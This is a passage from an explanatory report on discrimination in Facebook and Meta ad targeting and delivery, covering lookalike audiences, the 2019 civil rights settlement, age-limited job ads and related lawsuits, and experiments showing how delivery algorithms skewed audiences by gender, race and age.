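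Lookalike audiences then let the advertiser expand the list. From each list of 10,000 voters, Speicher and colleagues had Facebook build lookalike audiences of about 21 million people, or 10% of its American users. One list contained Black voters. Among the 4.2 million people Facebook ranked as most similar to them, African American affinity was 5.2 times as common as among American users in general, compared with 5.5 times in the original list. The bias mostly weakened further down the ranking, and one audience, the closest match to a list of white voters, fell below the 1.25 threshold.

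Speicher and colleagues used the audience sizes that Facebook's tool reported and did not run any ads. They showed what a malicious advertiser could do, but did not study what landlords did. Lookalike audiences still weaken Facebook's argument that advertisers alone choose the audience, because Facebook's software picked all 21 million people. A careless employer could also produce the same result unintentionally by uploading a list of its current staff.

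### The settlement of March 2019

Facebook settled five lawsuits and charges together in March 2019. They included the housing suit, the California case and complaints by job seekers. In its *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) with the National Fair Housing Alliance and the three local groups, Facebook agreed to pay them $1.95 million and give them $500,000 in advertising credit, and it denied any wrongdoing. That agreement covered only housing ads, but the settlements as a whole applied the same rules to job and credit ads. *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by the two sides, lists the main changes, and *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief*, the annex on remedies, gives the exact terms. For ads in all three categories:

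- Advertisers could no longer choose people by age, gender or ZIP code.
- Any location had to include everything within 15 miles of the chosen point. This circle covers about 700 square miles, or roughly ten times the area of Brooklyn.
- Facebook had to remove every category that described a protected group or whose name appeared to be associated with one. Advertisers could use the remaining categories only to include people, not to exclude them.
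- The lookalike tool could not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code or membership of Facebook groups.

Facebook also had to ask advertisers whether their ad was for housing, a job or credit, and send those who said yes to a separate portal with the reduced targeting options. It agreed to set up a page where anyone, including people the advertisers had not targeted, could search all current housing ads. The page helps only people who know to look there, but it is the only remedy in the settlement that directly addresses the problem of people not knowing about an ad.

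The settlement still left several ways for ads to exclude people. The test for categories depended on their names, so a proxy with an innocent name could pass. The settlement set no limit on uploaded customer lists, which Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, later described as a known risk. The lookalike tool could still use a person's profession, field of study and online behavior, all of which tend to differ between men and women. Facebook promised only to study possible bias in ad delivery and discuss the results with the plaintiff groups. In return, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its partners gave up any claims over the targeting tools for the three years of the agreement.

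After the settlement, charges against more than 70 employers over job ads that excluded women or older workers were still pending, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*. The federal housing department filed its own charge against Facebook later the same month.

### What advertisers could still do

After the new portal opened in the autumn of 2019, ProPublica tried to bypass it by buying dozens of job and housing ads that November without declaring them as such. Facebook's software caught a few, including one with the phrase "the right gentleman for the job", but let most through, even when the text included "We're hiring" or "Rent this home". ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* describes job ads aimed only at men under 40, and a housing ad aimed at married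 people aged 25 to 45 who were interested in parenting. Facebook replied that it had not closely monitored how advertisers bought such ads until December 4, and that it would have stopped these ads after that date. In August 2020, The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* reported on further discriminatory job ads, although Facebook had by then dropped the multicultural affinity category.

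Other ads followed the rules but still reached lopsided audiences. Dolese Bros., a construction supplier in Oklahoma, used the portal to advertise for truck drivers and wanted applicants of either sex. More than 20,000 people saw the ad, and 87% of them were men. The video showed a male driver, and the company had targeted interests it thought would appeal to truck drivers, so either the targeting or the delivery could explain the figure. Nobody outside Facebook can separate the two without knowing what share of the eligible audience was male. The company could not correct the imbalance because the new rules barred it from asking Facebook to show the ad to more women.

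The Special Ad Audience is the modified lookalike tool that came out of the settlement. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared it with the ordinary lookalike tool. They gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters, varied the share of men on the lists, and ran the same search engine ad to the audiences each tool produced. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad in the lookalike audience and 91.2% in the Special Ad Audience. Removing gender from the inputs had lowered the share of women by only about five percentage points. Lists of people in a single age range gave similar results.

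Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. Sapiezynski and colleagues built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina. They then used Facebook's tool to estimate how many people an ad could reach before and after excluding a separate list of 900,000 Black or white voters. The drop in the estimate showed how many people on the excluded list were in the audience.

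| Original list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| All Black | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| All white | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| All white | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures the Special Ad Audience is slightly more skewed by race than the tool it replaced. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 new lists for each race, it was slightly less skewed. The difference was small in both cases. The method for race covers only people on the voter lists, and most people in these audiences were not on them, so the result for race is suggestive and the result for gender is much firmer.

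Sapiezynski and colleagues then took the role of an employer, Facebook, looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook work email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. A job ad sent to a Special Ad Audience based on these users reached 88% men, compared with 54% when the audience came from random phone numbers. Facebook had removed the listed fields as it promised, and the researchers did not accuse it of breaking the settlement, but the remaining fields and behavior carried much of the same information.

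### The limits in 2026

The Special Ad Audience ended in 2022, when Meta settled a US federal lawsuit over both it and the lookalike tool. Under Meta's rules, as updated in May 2026, advertisers of homes, jobs and financial products cannot use a lookalike tool, exclude places or interests, or target by behavior or demographics. The limits on age, gender and location that the freight company met in Columbus also apply. Meta extended the system to Canada in December 2020 and to Europe a year later, with some differences, such as still letting credit advertisers in Europe choose an age range. Since January 2025 the American rules have covered financial products in general, not only credit. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for ads that advertisers have not declared.

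Google announced similar limits in 2020. It barred housing, job and credit advertisers in the United States and Canada from targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code.

Meta still allows uploaded customer lists for housing ads if its system marks the list as eligible, but its developer guide does not explain what makes a list eligible. If the system does not check who is on the list, a landlord whose past tenants were nearly all white can still advertise an apartment only to them.

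## Job ads withheld from older workers

Until late 2019, employers could keep older people from seeing a job ad on Facebook by lowering the ad's upper age limit, without needing a proxy for age. Facebook's form required every advertiser to set an age range. The default was 18 to 65 and over, so anyone advertising to people aged 18 to 40 had changed it. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2017) filed by Communications Workers of America, an American union, Facebook's tutorial on choosing an audience used 18 to 34 as its example. Many recruiters probably saw limiting the age range as an ordinary marketing choice, like picking a city.

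### The ads that readers collected

On December 20, 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large employers had targeted job ads on Facebook at particular age groups. ProPublica found the ads among those its readers had collected from Facebook for a project on political advertising. Many came with a note from Facebook explaining why the user was seeing the ad, and some of these notes gave the targeted age range.

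The phone company Verizon aimed an ad for financial analysts at people aged 25 to 36 who lived in Washington or had recently visited, and who had shown an interest in finance. The delivery company UPS aimed an ad for part-time package handlers at people aged 18 to 24, and the insurer State Farm aimed a hiring promotion at people aged 19 to 35. Amazon advertised some distribution center jobs to people aged 18 to 50. Facebook aimed many of its own job ads at people aged 25 to 60.

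Google and LinkedIn offered similar options. ProPublica bought job ads that excluded everyone over 40, and both companies approved them instantly. LinkedIn then began blocking age ranges on job ads unless the employer affirmed that the ad was not discriminatory.

Some employers said they had made a mistake. Amazon said it had corrected its ads, and the software company HubSpot blamed inexperience for targeting an ad for a social media director at people aged 27 to 40. But Deb Andrychuk, whose firm places job ads for employers, said clients sometimes asked for age targeting because they wanted "younger blood".

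### One part of a wider effort

Target, State Farm, UPS and Facebook defended their age-limited ads as part of broader recruiting that reached candidates of all ages. Facebook vice president Rob Goldman called age targeting "an accepted industry practice" when employers used it responsibly.

This defense may well be true of some employers. A company that runs one ad for people under 30 and another for people over 50 is recruiting both groups, but someone who saw only the first ad might think it was ignoring older workers. ProPublica's readers had collected individual ads, not whole campaigns.

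Even if the defense is true of every employer, older workers can still miss most of the ads. Suppose that 20 employers each run five job ads on Facebook in a year, four shown only to people under 45 and one to all adults. Each employer can truthfully say that its recruiting reaches every age, but a 30-year-old is eligible to see all 100 ads and a 55-year-old only 20. If both have a 5% chance of seeing each ad they are eligible for, the 30-year-old sees five ads on average and the 55-year-old sees one. About 36% of 55-year-olds would see no ads, compared with fewer than 1% of 30-year-olds.

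The union's complaint lists 22 age ranges that 12 employers allegedly used, counting two related Cox companies as one. The three job seekers who sued alongside the union were 45, 57 and 67. The table shows how many of the ranges include each of them, with a 30-year-old for comparison.

| Age | Ranges that include this age, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 22 |
| 45 | 16 |
| 57 | 2 |
| 67 | 0 |

Ten of the 22 age ranges end at 54 or 55, so different employers excluded many of the same people. But the union's lawyers listed only ads that excluded older workers, so the table does not show what share of all job ads a 57-year-old could see.

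Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share. *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), a later complaint by lawyers for job seekers, puts the share of American employers that excluded older people or women from their Facebook job ads in 2017 at about a third, but it cites no source. Even if that figure is right, most employers did not set such limits. ProPublica reported that in December 2017 two US senators asked the platforms how many of their job ads were targeted by age. With that number and the age ranges, outsiders could test the defense properly.

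The defense also depends on whether older workers hear of the jobs in other ways. Several companies compared their Facebook ads to ads in magazines for particular age groups, such as Teen Vogue, but anyone can buy Teen Vogue, while Facebook doesn't show an ad to people outside its age range. HubSpot said it had also posted its social media job on LinkedIn and other sites, where anyone could apply. Mark Edelstein, a 58-year-old social media strategist in St. Louis, spent most of his days searching LinkedIn and similar sites, but learned of the job only when ProPublica told him about it. He said he would have applied. His is only one case, but it shows that an open posting doesn't always reach a qualified person who is actively looking.

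Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi cite a 1977 case in which a company advertised homes in general newspapers and in papers read mainly by one racial group. A federal court in Michigan found illegal steering because the company had not also advertised in papers read mainly by the other group. By the same reasoning, an employer that runs extra ads for young people would need to run extra ads for older people too. But a court might not apply reasoning from a case about race and housing to age and jobs.

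### What the age law forbids in a job notice

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids employers, employment agencies and unions to publish a job notice or advertisement that indicates a preference, limitation or discrimination based on age (29 U.S.C. 623(e)). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, lists examples of forbidden wording in a rule, including "age 25 to 35", "young" and "recent college graduate".

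A targeted ad doesn't need any such wording, because the employer sets the age limit in a form the public doesn't see. T-Mobile and Amazon, two of the companies the union sued, therefore argued that the act prohibits only ads with discriminatory content and did not stop them from choosing who received their ads.

Lawyers for the older workers answered that choosing an audience by age itself indicates a preference. They compared it to the "male" and "female" columns in which newspapers once printed job ads. The EEOC treats placing an ad in such a column as expressing a preference, whatever the ad's wording. The comparison is imperfect, because readers could see the column headings. The lawyers also argued that the ads did state an age range. A user who asked why they were seeing one of T-Mobile's ads got a note that the company "wants to reach people ages 18 to 38". This argument works only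 if the note counts as part of the ad.

A 50-year-old who reads "age 25 to 35" in a newspaper job ad may be put off, but at least knows that the job exists and can apply anyway. For this reason, Romer-Friedman told a House subcommittee, an ad hidden from older workers is arguably more harmful (*Testimony of Peter Romer-Friedman*, 2020). The federal housing department had addressed the choice of audience in its rules on housing ads about 40 years earlier, but he said the EEOC still had no such regulation for job ads.

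Some employers had a business reason for their limits. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, advertised entry-level analyst jobs to people aged 18 to 64. It said that people aged 65 or over made up about a quarter of those who clicked on its untargeted ads but almost never applied for the analyst job, so showing them the ad wasted money. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told ProPublica that the act lets employers consider reasonable factors such as cost, even ones that closely track age, as long as they do not rely on age explicitly. Goldman Sachs had relied on age explicitly, so this exception would probably not have protected it. (Whether job applicants can sue over a neutral rule that disadvantages older people is disputed, but an age limit is not a neutral rule.)

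### The union's lawsuit

The Communications Workers of America filed its suit in a California federal court on the day the investigation appeared. To challenge the whole pattern in one case, the union sued T-Mobile, Amazon and the Cox companies and asked the court to treat hundreds of other employers as a class of defendants. It explained in its complaint that the exclusions could reduce the hiring of older people even at a company that treated every application fairly, because fewer of them would hear of the job and apply.

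Amazon replied that it had not prevented anyone from learning about its jobs or applying for them. The companies also argued that the job seekers lacked standing, meaning that they had not been personally injured in a way that entitled them to sue.

In March 2020 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to file a new one. Law Street Media's *Court Grants Leave to Amend Job Ad Discrimination Suit* reports that she accepted the lost chance to apply as a possible injury, but not the lost job or wages, because they might not have been hired. The plaintiffs also had to show that they were qualified for and interested in the particular jobs advertised. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, T-Mobile Defeat Claims Based On Age-Targeted Ads*, she found that the allegation that the companies had advertised for "a range" of positions was too vague.

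The judge recognized that this test was difficult for people who had never seen the ads. She ordered T-Mobile and Amazon to hand over every age-targeted job ad they had sent to Facebook users in California between December 2016 and December 2017, so that the plaintiffs could look for jobs they would have wanted. This solved part of the problem, but the union's original complaint had described hundreds of employers and millions of workers, and the dispute was now about whether a few people would have applied for particular jobs at two companies.

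The plaintiffs filed a new version of their complaint in June 2020. The companies answered that it rested on "an implausible series of assumptions", according to the timeline in Law360's *Bradley et al v. T-Mobile US, Inc. et al*. In January 2021 the two sides settled on undisclosed terms and the plaintiffs withdrew the suit, so the court never ruled on whether hiding a job ad from older people violates the provision on job notices.

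### The EEOC's findings on seven employers

The EEOC did take a position on that question. From January 2018, the union and several workers filed charges, which are formal complaints to the agency, against 66 employers. According to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*, 56 of these charges concerned only age and 10 concerned both age and sex. In July 2019 the EEOC found "reasonable cause" to believe that seven of the employers had broken the law:

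- Capital One, Edward Jones, Enterprise Holdings and DriveTime, by excluding older workers.
- Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing, by excluding both older workers and women.

The findings became public that September through the T-Mobile case. ProPublica noted that they appeared to be the EEOC's first on targeted advertising. The agency found that an employer breaks the law by "limiting the audience" for a job ad to younger applicants, regardless of the ad's wording.

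A finding of reasonable cause is not a court judgment. It usually leads to settlement talks, and the dispute can go to court if those fail. Banking Dive reported that all seven employers denied wrongdoing. In Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ad Bias Claims Would Be Tough to Prove, Lawyers Say* (2019), lawyers and professors predicted that employers would have the advantage in court. All the ads dated from 2018 or earlier, before Facebook removed the age setting for job ads. Romer-Friedman's firm had by then also sued real estate companies over age limits in apartment ads.

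### The trucking charge against Meta

Removing the age setting did not guarantee that older workers would see the ads. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, a nonprofit of women truck drivers, filed an EEOC charge against Meta, alleging that its delivery system steered job ads away from women and older people even when employers wanted to reach everyone.

Outsiders can rarely check this, because Meta's public Ad Library gives the age and sex of an ad's audience only for ads classified as about social issues, elections or politics. Some job ads ended up in that category, intentionally or by mistake. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, who represented the organization, found more than 75 of them from 2020 to 2022 that were open to all adults. The table gives three examples, along with the make-up of the Facebook users Meta listed as interested in job hunting.

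| Audience | Women | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, Raleigh-Durham | 5% | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | under 1% | 9% |
| Hospitality and food service at a health care facility | 83% | 13% |
| Users interested in job hunting | 54% | 28% |

Whether men or women were overrepresented depended on the kind of job, but people aged 55 or over were underrepresented in all three audiences. The lawyers report that most of the ads they collected reached disproportionately few older people. If this is typical, the skews by age do not cancel out across job ads, though the skews by sex may partly do so.

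The evidence has weaknesses. The lawyers chose the ads, and job ads placed in the political category may be unusual. Their comparison audience is also not the eligible audience of any particular ad, since an employer could have narrowed its audience by interest, for example, and job hunters around Raleigh may differ from those in the rest of the country. The lawyers reply that the permitted interests are mostly balanced, and that women make up 51% of the users interested in construction. This makes it hard to attribute an audience with almost no women to targeting, but it is weaker evidence about the smaller differences by age. Clicks on Goldman Sachs's untargeted ads also show that older people do not always respond less to job ads.

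The lawyers also found that some employers could still set age limits. In September 2022, ads that mentioned hiring were running with a maximum age of 54, or 64 in one case. One ad, for an engineering job at the Portland Bureau of Transportation, was limited to people aged 25 to 54. Facebook showed it at least 30,000 times, and only 4% of the people who saw it were aged 45 to 54, although that age group made up 29% of job hunters between 25 and 54. The targeting excluded everyone over 54, and the delivery also mostly missed people just below the limit.

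To hold Meta liable under the federal laws on job discrimination, the lawyers must show that it acts as an employment agency. They rely partly on a 1972 Mississippi decision that a newspaper could count as one if it actively sorted job ads into male and female columns. They argue that Meta does something similar when its software decides who sees each ad, and they point to a Facebook help page that lists age and gender among the factors the software may use. The EEOC's 2019 findings concerned employers that had set an age limit themselves, so the agency would have to go further to find against Meta over a skew no employer asked for. Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022) reports that Meta responded to the charge by calling fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and saying it was working with civil rights groups, academics and regulators.

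Lawyers from the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organization for older Americans, joined the case in December 2023. The EEOC was still investigating then, according to AARP (2023). The charge asks for changes to Meta's delivery system and compensation for the affected workers.

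## The 2019 experiment: identical targeting, different audiences

When lawyers for Real Women in Trucking found a truck driver ad that almost no women had seen, they could not rule out that the employer had narrowed the audience. Researchers can rule this out by buying the ads themselves. *Discrimination through optimization*, by Ali and colleagues, was the first experiment to show that Facebook's delivery system alone could skew an ad's audience. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads and published their results in April 2019, within a week of the federal housing department's charge against Facebook. Facebook had responded that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part in discrimination.

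The experiment showed what ad delivery could do in 2019. Meta has since changed its ranking models and added a correction for housing, job and credit ads, so the figures do not measure how skewed a job ad is in 2026.

### A science ad that more men saw

Part of the experiment tested an idea from an earlier study, *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019), which examined a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad ran in 191 countries and always targeted both men and women, yet it reached over 20% more men than women.

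Women clicked on the ad 1.67 times per thousand showings and men only 1.31 times, so it is unlikely that the software had learned to show it to women less often because they were less interested. Women were not scarce on Facebook, and the gap in who saw the ad was not measurably wider in countries where fewer women worked or went to school.

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that price was the likely cause. Facebook suggested higher bids for reaching women than for reaching men, and the difference was especially large in the age group where the ad's gender gap was widest. Shops have a reason to pay more to reach women, because at one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something. The careers website set the same maximum bid for everyone, at first $0.20 a click, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women, just as the dispatcher ad lost the auction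 for Sam to a cosmetics company.

Lambrecht and Tucker had only one ad, though, and did not experiment with its price. Ali and colleagues did.

### How the experiment worked

Ali and colleagues ran ads in sets. The ads in each set differed in one respect, such as the budget or the picture, but had the same targeting and ran at the same time, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. Most had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours, with clicks on a link as the goal. The researchers counted people reached, not impressions, so repeat views did not affect the results.

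For many of the ads, the researchers built audiences from 20 lists of a million random phone numbers each. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. No number appeared on two lists, so copies of an ad could run at the same time without competing for the same users.

Facebook reported the age and gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race from the television market, which Facebook did report. Using North Carolina's public voter records, they uploaded a list that contained only white voters from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington, and only Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. Anyone Facebook reported reaching near Raleigh was therefore almost certainly white.

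People near Raleigh may differ from people near Charlotte in ways unrelated to race, such as the price of homes, and this could skew the results. Ali and colleagues therefore ran each housing ad twice, the second time with a list that reversed the regions.

Suppose each list has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black users, and a housing ad appeals more to people near Raleigh, so it reaches 30% of white users there and 20% of white users near Charlotte. Suppose also that in both places Facebook is one and a half times as likely to show the ad to a Black user as to a white user, so it reaches 45% of Black users near Raleigh and 30% near Charlotte.

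| List | White users reached | Black users reached | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White voters near Raleigh, Black voters near Charlotte | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Black voters near Raleigh, white voters near Charlotte | 200 | 450 | 69% |
| Both lists together | 500 | 750 | 60% |

With only the first list, the ad seems to treat the races equally because its appeal near Raleigh hides the racial skew, while the second list alone makes the skew look larger than it is. The two lists combined give 750 Black users and 500 white users, the true ratio of 1.5 to 1.

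Each of the real lists had 400,000 white and 400,000 Black voters, but the eligible audience may not have been half Black, since more voters of one race may have Facebook accounts or spend more time on the site. Ali and colleagues therefore reported skew only when two ads with the same targeting, running at the same time, reached different proportions of Black and white users.

### Small budgets reached fewer women

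Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The pattern held whether they targeted the random phone lists or all American users.

This fits the price explanation, since a small budget wins mainly the cheapest auctions. The researchers could not see Facebook's individual bids, so they inferred this explanation from the audiences. But the ads differed only in budget, so the budget must have caused the change in some way.

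### Pictures that people could not see

An ad's content affected who saw it much more than its budget did. Ali and colleagues ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics with the same budget and no targeting by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was on average over 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. They also advertised lists of the year's best albums to the North Carolina voters. White users made up 80% of the audience for the country music list, 13% for the hip-hop list and 45% for a general list.

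To find out which part of an ad mattered most, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a blank picture and a link. Men then made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the large gap.

Viewers' clicks do not seem to explain the skew. Facebook's software could have learned from them if men had clicked more on the bodybuilding picture, but the skew was present from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. The researchers also swapped the pictures in two running ads after about six and a half hours. The ads' audiences switched within an hour, although there had been no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

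A further test used pictures that people could not see. The researchers took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men, such as a military scene, and five that would stereotypically interest women, such as a rose. They made copies that were 98% transparent, which looked like plain white squares on Facebook, though the image files still held the original data. Men made up about 43% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and 39% for the invisible "female" ones. When the researchers repeated the test with all American users as the eligible audience, the figures were about 60% and 45%. The invisible pictures skewed the audience about as much as the visible ones did.

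Everyone who saw these ads saw a white square, so viewers could not have reacted differently to the pictures. Facebook's software had almost certainly analyzed the image files and predicted who would be interested. The test shows that delivery can skew an audience without any response to the ad itself. It does not rule out a role for users' past behavior, because the software may have based its predictions on how people had responded to similar pictures.

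The gap between the "male" and "female" pictures was also much wider with the larger audience. Ali and colleagues had expected this, because a larger audience gives the software more people to choose from. The March 2019 settlement pushed housing, job and credit advertisers toward broader audiences. It took some harmful choices away from advertisers, but left the delivery software to decide more about who sees an ad.

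### The job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 kinds of job, with links to real listings. They ran five versions of each ad for 24 hours. Four of the versions pictured a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth had no people in it. All 55 ads had the same budget and the same eligible audience of North Carolina voters. Combining the five versions of each ad, they found:

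- Lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white.
- Supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women.
- Taxi driver jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black.
- Janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65% women and over 75% Black.

Nine men saw the lumber ads for every woman who did, and nearly six women saw the cashier ads for every man. The researchers compared every pair of jobs, using a strict statistical test to allow for the number of comparisons. Most of the differences were still too large to be explained by chance.

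These skews run in opposite directions, as they did in the University of Southern California team's experiment, so they show only that women and Black users see ads for different jobs, not that they see fewer job ads overall. Ali and colleagues did not compare what the jobs paid.

The housing ads varied in whether the home was for rent or for sale, and in whether it looked cheap or luxurious. The researchers used both lists for these ads, so regional differences cannot explain the results. The estimated Black share of the audience ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to over 72% for luxury rentals. The researchers found little difference by gender.

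A generic ad that linked to Google, which the researchers ran at the same time for comparison, also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black. So the luxury rental ads went to about the same mix of people as an ad that had nothing to do with housing. The ads for cheap houses were the unusual ones, because they reached proportionally fewer Black users. (An article in The Intercept about the study gives other housing figures, including audiences over 85% white, which do not match those in the published paper.)

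### Separating price from prediction

Competition from other advertisers cannot explain why the lumber and cashier ads reached such different people, because it changes the price of reaching a person for every job ad in the set.

Suppose the strongest rival ad is worth $0.24 in auctions for women and $0.20 in auctions for men, and the lumber ad and the cashier ad both bid $20 a click. If we again leave out ad quality, each job ad needs a predicted click rate above 1.2% to reach a woman and above 1% to reach a man. If the software predicts 1.1% for everyone, both ads reach men but not women. To reach mostly women, the cashier ad needs a higher predicted click rate for women than for men.

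Price and prediction can still both affect who sees a single ad. Because women cost more to reach, price may have increased the lumber ads' skew toward men and reduced the cashier ads' skew toward women. The experiment shows that both causes exist, but not how much each contributed to the 90% figure.

The experiment does not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. If men are more likely to click on ads for lumber jobs, an accurate model will show those ads to more men. Later audits tested whether differences in qualifications could explain such skews.

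### What the experiment could not measure

Ali and colleagues wrote the ads themselves, and they warned that their lumber ads might not be typical of all lumber ads. There is some evidence that delivery also skews the ads of ordinary advertisers. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) includes an analysis of ads that real advertisers ran with Facebook's default targeting, which is the broadest possible. Some types of ad still reached age groups and genders unevenly, and delivery skewed some types toward Hispanic users. But the study focused on harmful ads such as scams, so it is weak evidence about job or housing ads.

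All the job and housing ads had clicks as their goal. An employer who chose reach or completed applications might get a different audience. Choosing reach probably does not remove the skew entirely, because the researchers had to use the reach setting for the invisible pictures. (With the click setting, Facebook adjusted the contrast and made them visible.)

The job ads also competed with each other for the same voters, which could have exaggerated the differences between them. Ali and colleagues think this mattered little, because their other experiments gave similar results whether or not the ads shared an audience.

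The figures for race are less certain than those for gender. About 10% of the people the ads reached were outside the chosen regions, perhaps because they had moved or were traveling, and the researchers could not infer their race. The first version of the paper wrongly put this share at 40% to 50%. The share was similar for every ad, so it probably didn't create the differences between them. The method also covered only registered voters recorded as Black or white, who made up 93% of the state's voter records.

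The race figures for the job ads have a further weakness because Ali and colleagues used a single larger list, with about 900,000 voters of each race, without reversing the regions. If people around Raleigh and Wilmington were more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, the audience for the lumber ads would look whiter than it was. The gender figures do not have this problem because they came directly from Facebook.

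Ali and colleagues did not track anyone after an ad appeared, so they don't know whether people who missed an ad would have applied, or whether they found the same job or home elsewhere. The experiment is strong evidence that some groups can miss ads more often than others, but it does not show that anyone missed out on a job or a home as a result.

### Facebook's response

MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) quotes a Facebook spokesperson, who said the company had made important changes to its targeting tools and knew this was "only a first step". The spokesperson said Facebook had been looking at its delivery system with academics and civil rights experts and was "exploring more changes". The statement did not dispute the findings, but Facebook asked the researchers to label their race figures as estimates, and they agreed.

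Ali and colleagues suggested that Facebook could turn off optimization for some ads and show them to a random sample of the eligible audience. It could also move housing, job and credit ads to a separate listing service that people search, or require the delivery software to meet a fairness standard. The researchers acknowledged that fair delivery could conflict with Facebook's revenue and its usefulness to advertisers. A random sample also might not remove the effect of price, since reaching some people would still cost advertisers more.

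### How the people pictured steer an ad

Ali and colleagues had varied the people pictured in their job ads, but their results did not settle whether this affected delivery. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues tested this directly in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). They bought 100 stock photos of people, evenly divided by race, gender and five age groups, and put each in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide.

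The researchers also improved the method for inferring race by using voters from two states, Florida and North Carolina, instead of regions within one state. This reduced the share of ads shown outside the chosen areas from about 10% to less than 1%. They also ran each ad with the two states reversed.

When the ad pictured a Black person, 73.8% of the audience was Black, compared with 56.3% when it pictured a white person. Ads picturing children went to more women. Facebook often showed pictures of young women to men aged 55 and over, so the audience did not always resemble the person pictured.

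Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and background, any of which could affect delivery. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used software to generate faces and change their apparent race, gender or age while keeping the rest of the image nearly the same. The gap by race was at least as large as with the stock photos. Ads with Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% Black on average, and ads with white adult faces reached one that was 50% Black.

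They then added these faces to ads for the same 11 kinds of job that Ali and colleagues had used. The kind of job still strongly affected who saw the ad, even with the regions reversed, so the earlier differences by race were probably not just regional. Picturing a Black person instead of a white person raised the Black share of the audience by about 10 percentage points on average. The effect was much larger for some jobs. A lumber ad that pictured a Black man reached an audience that was 55% Black, compared with 28% when it pictured a white man.

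An employer who cannot target Black applicants may be able to reach more of them by picturing Black workers. Picturing women may not bring in more women, because the gender of the person pictured had no significant effect on the gender of the audience for job ads. Dolese Bros., the Oklahoma firm whose truck driver ad reached an audience that was 87% men, might not have reached a larger share of women with a woman in its video.

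In job ads, employers often picture the people who already dominate an occupation. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) examined job ads collected from Meta's Ad Library in January 2023. Of 159 advertisers that pictured people in their truck driver ads, 57% pictured only men. Of 259 that pictured people in their ads for nurses, 42% pictured only women. The practice was much less common among advertisers that used many different pictures. The Ad Library does not show who saw these ads, so the study could not measure how the pictures affected delivery.

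Nagaraj Rao and Korolova illustrate the possible effect with a calculation based on the lumber ads. An employer runs 100 ads for lumber jobs, of which 51 picture a white man and 49 a Black man. If the ads reach audiences of equal size, the white share of the total is:

(51 × 72% + 49 × 45%) ÷ 100 ≈ 58.8%

They describe this as a two-point difference in pictures turning into a 17.5-point gap between white and Black viewers, but most of the gap comes from Facebook showing lumber ads to more white people on average. With exactly 50 pictures of each race, the audience would already be 58.5% white, and the uneven choice of pictures adds only about 0.3 points to that share. Pictures matter much more for an employer that always uses the same kind. If all 100 ads pictured white men, the audience would be 72% white.

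Using a balanced set of pictures may not be enough either, because Meta can decide how much to spend on each one. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) ran Instagram ads for wedding photographers with identical targeting but different pictures of couples. Women made up 84% of the people who saw the full pictures of light-skinned couples, but 39% of those who saw close-ups cropped from them. Viewers were also more likely to "like" the close-ups when the couple had lighter skin.

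Sehgal and Svirsky then ran ads picturing lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people on a shared budget and let Meta's tool divide it. The tool moves money toward the ads that get more engagement, and it spent about 64% of the budget on the ads with lighter-skinned people. An employer who used this tool for a job ad could upload equal numbers of both kinds of picture and still pay mostly to show one kind. But the researchers tested only ads for wedding photographers, which Meta's correction for housing, job and credit ads does not cover.

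## Job and credit audits that test the relevance defense
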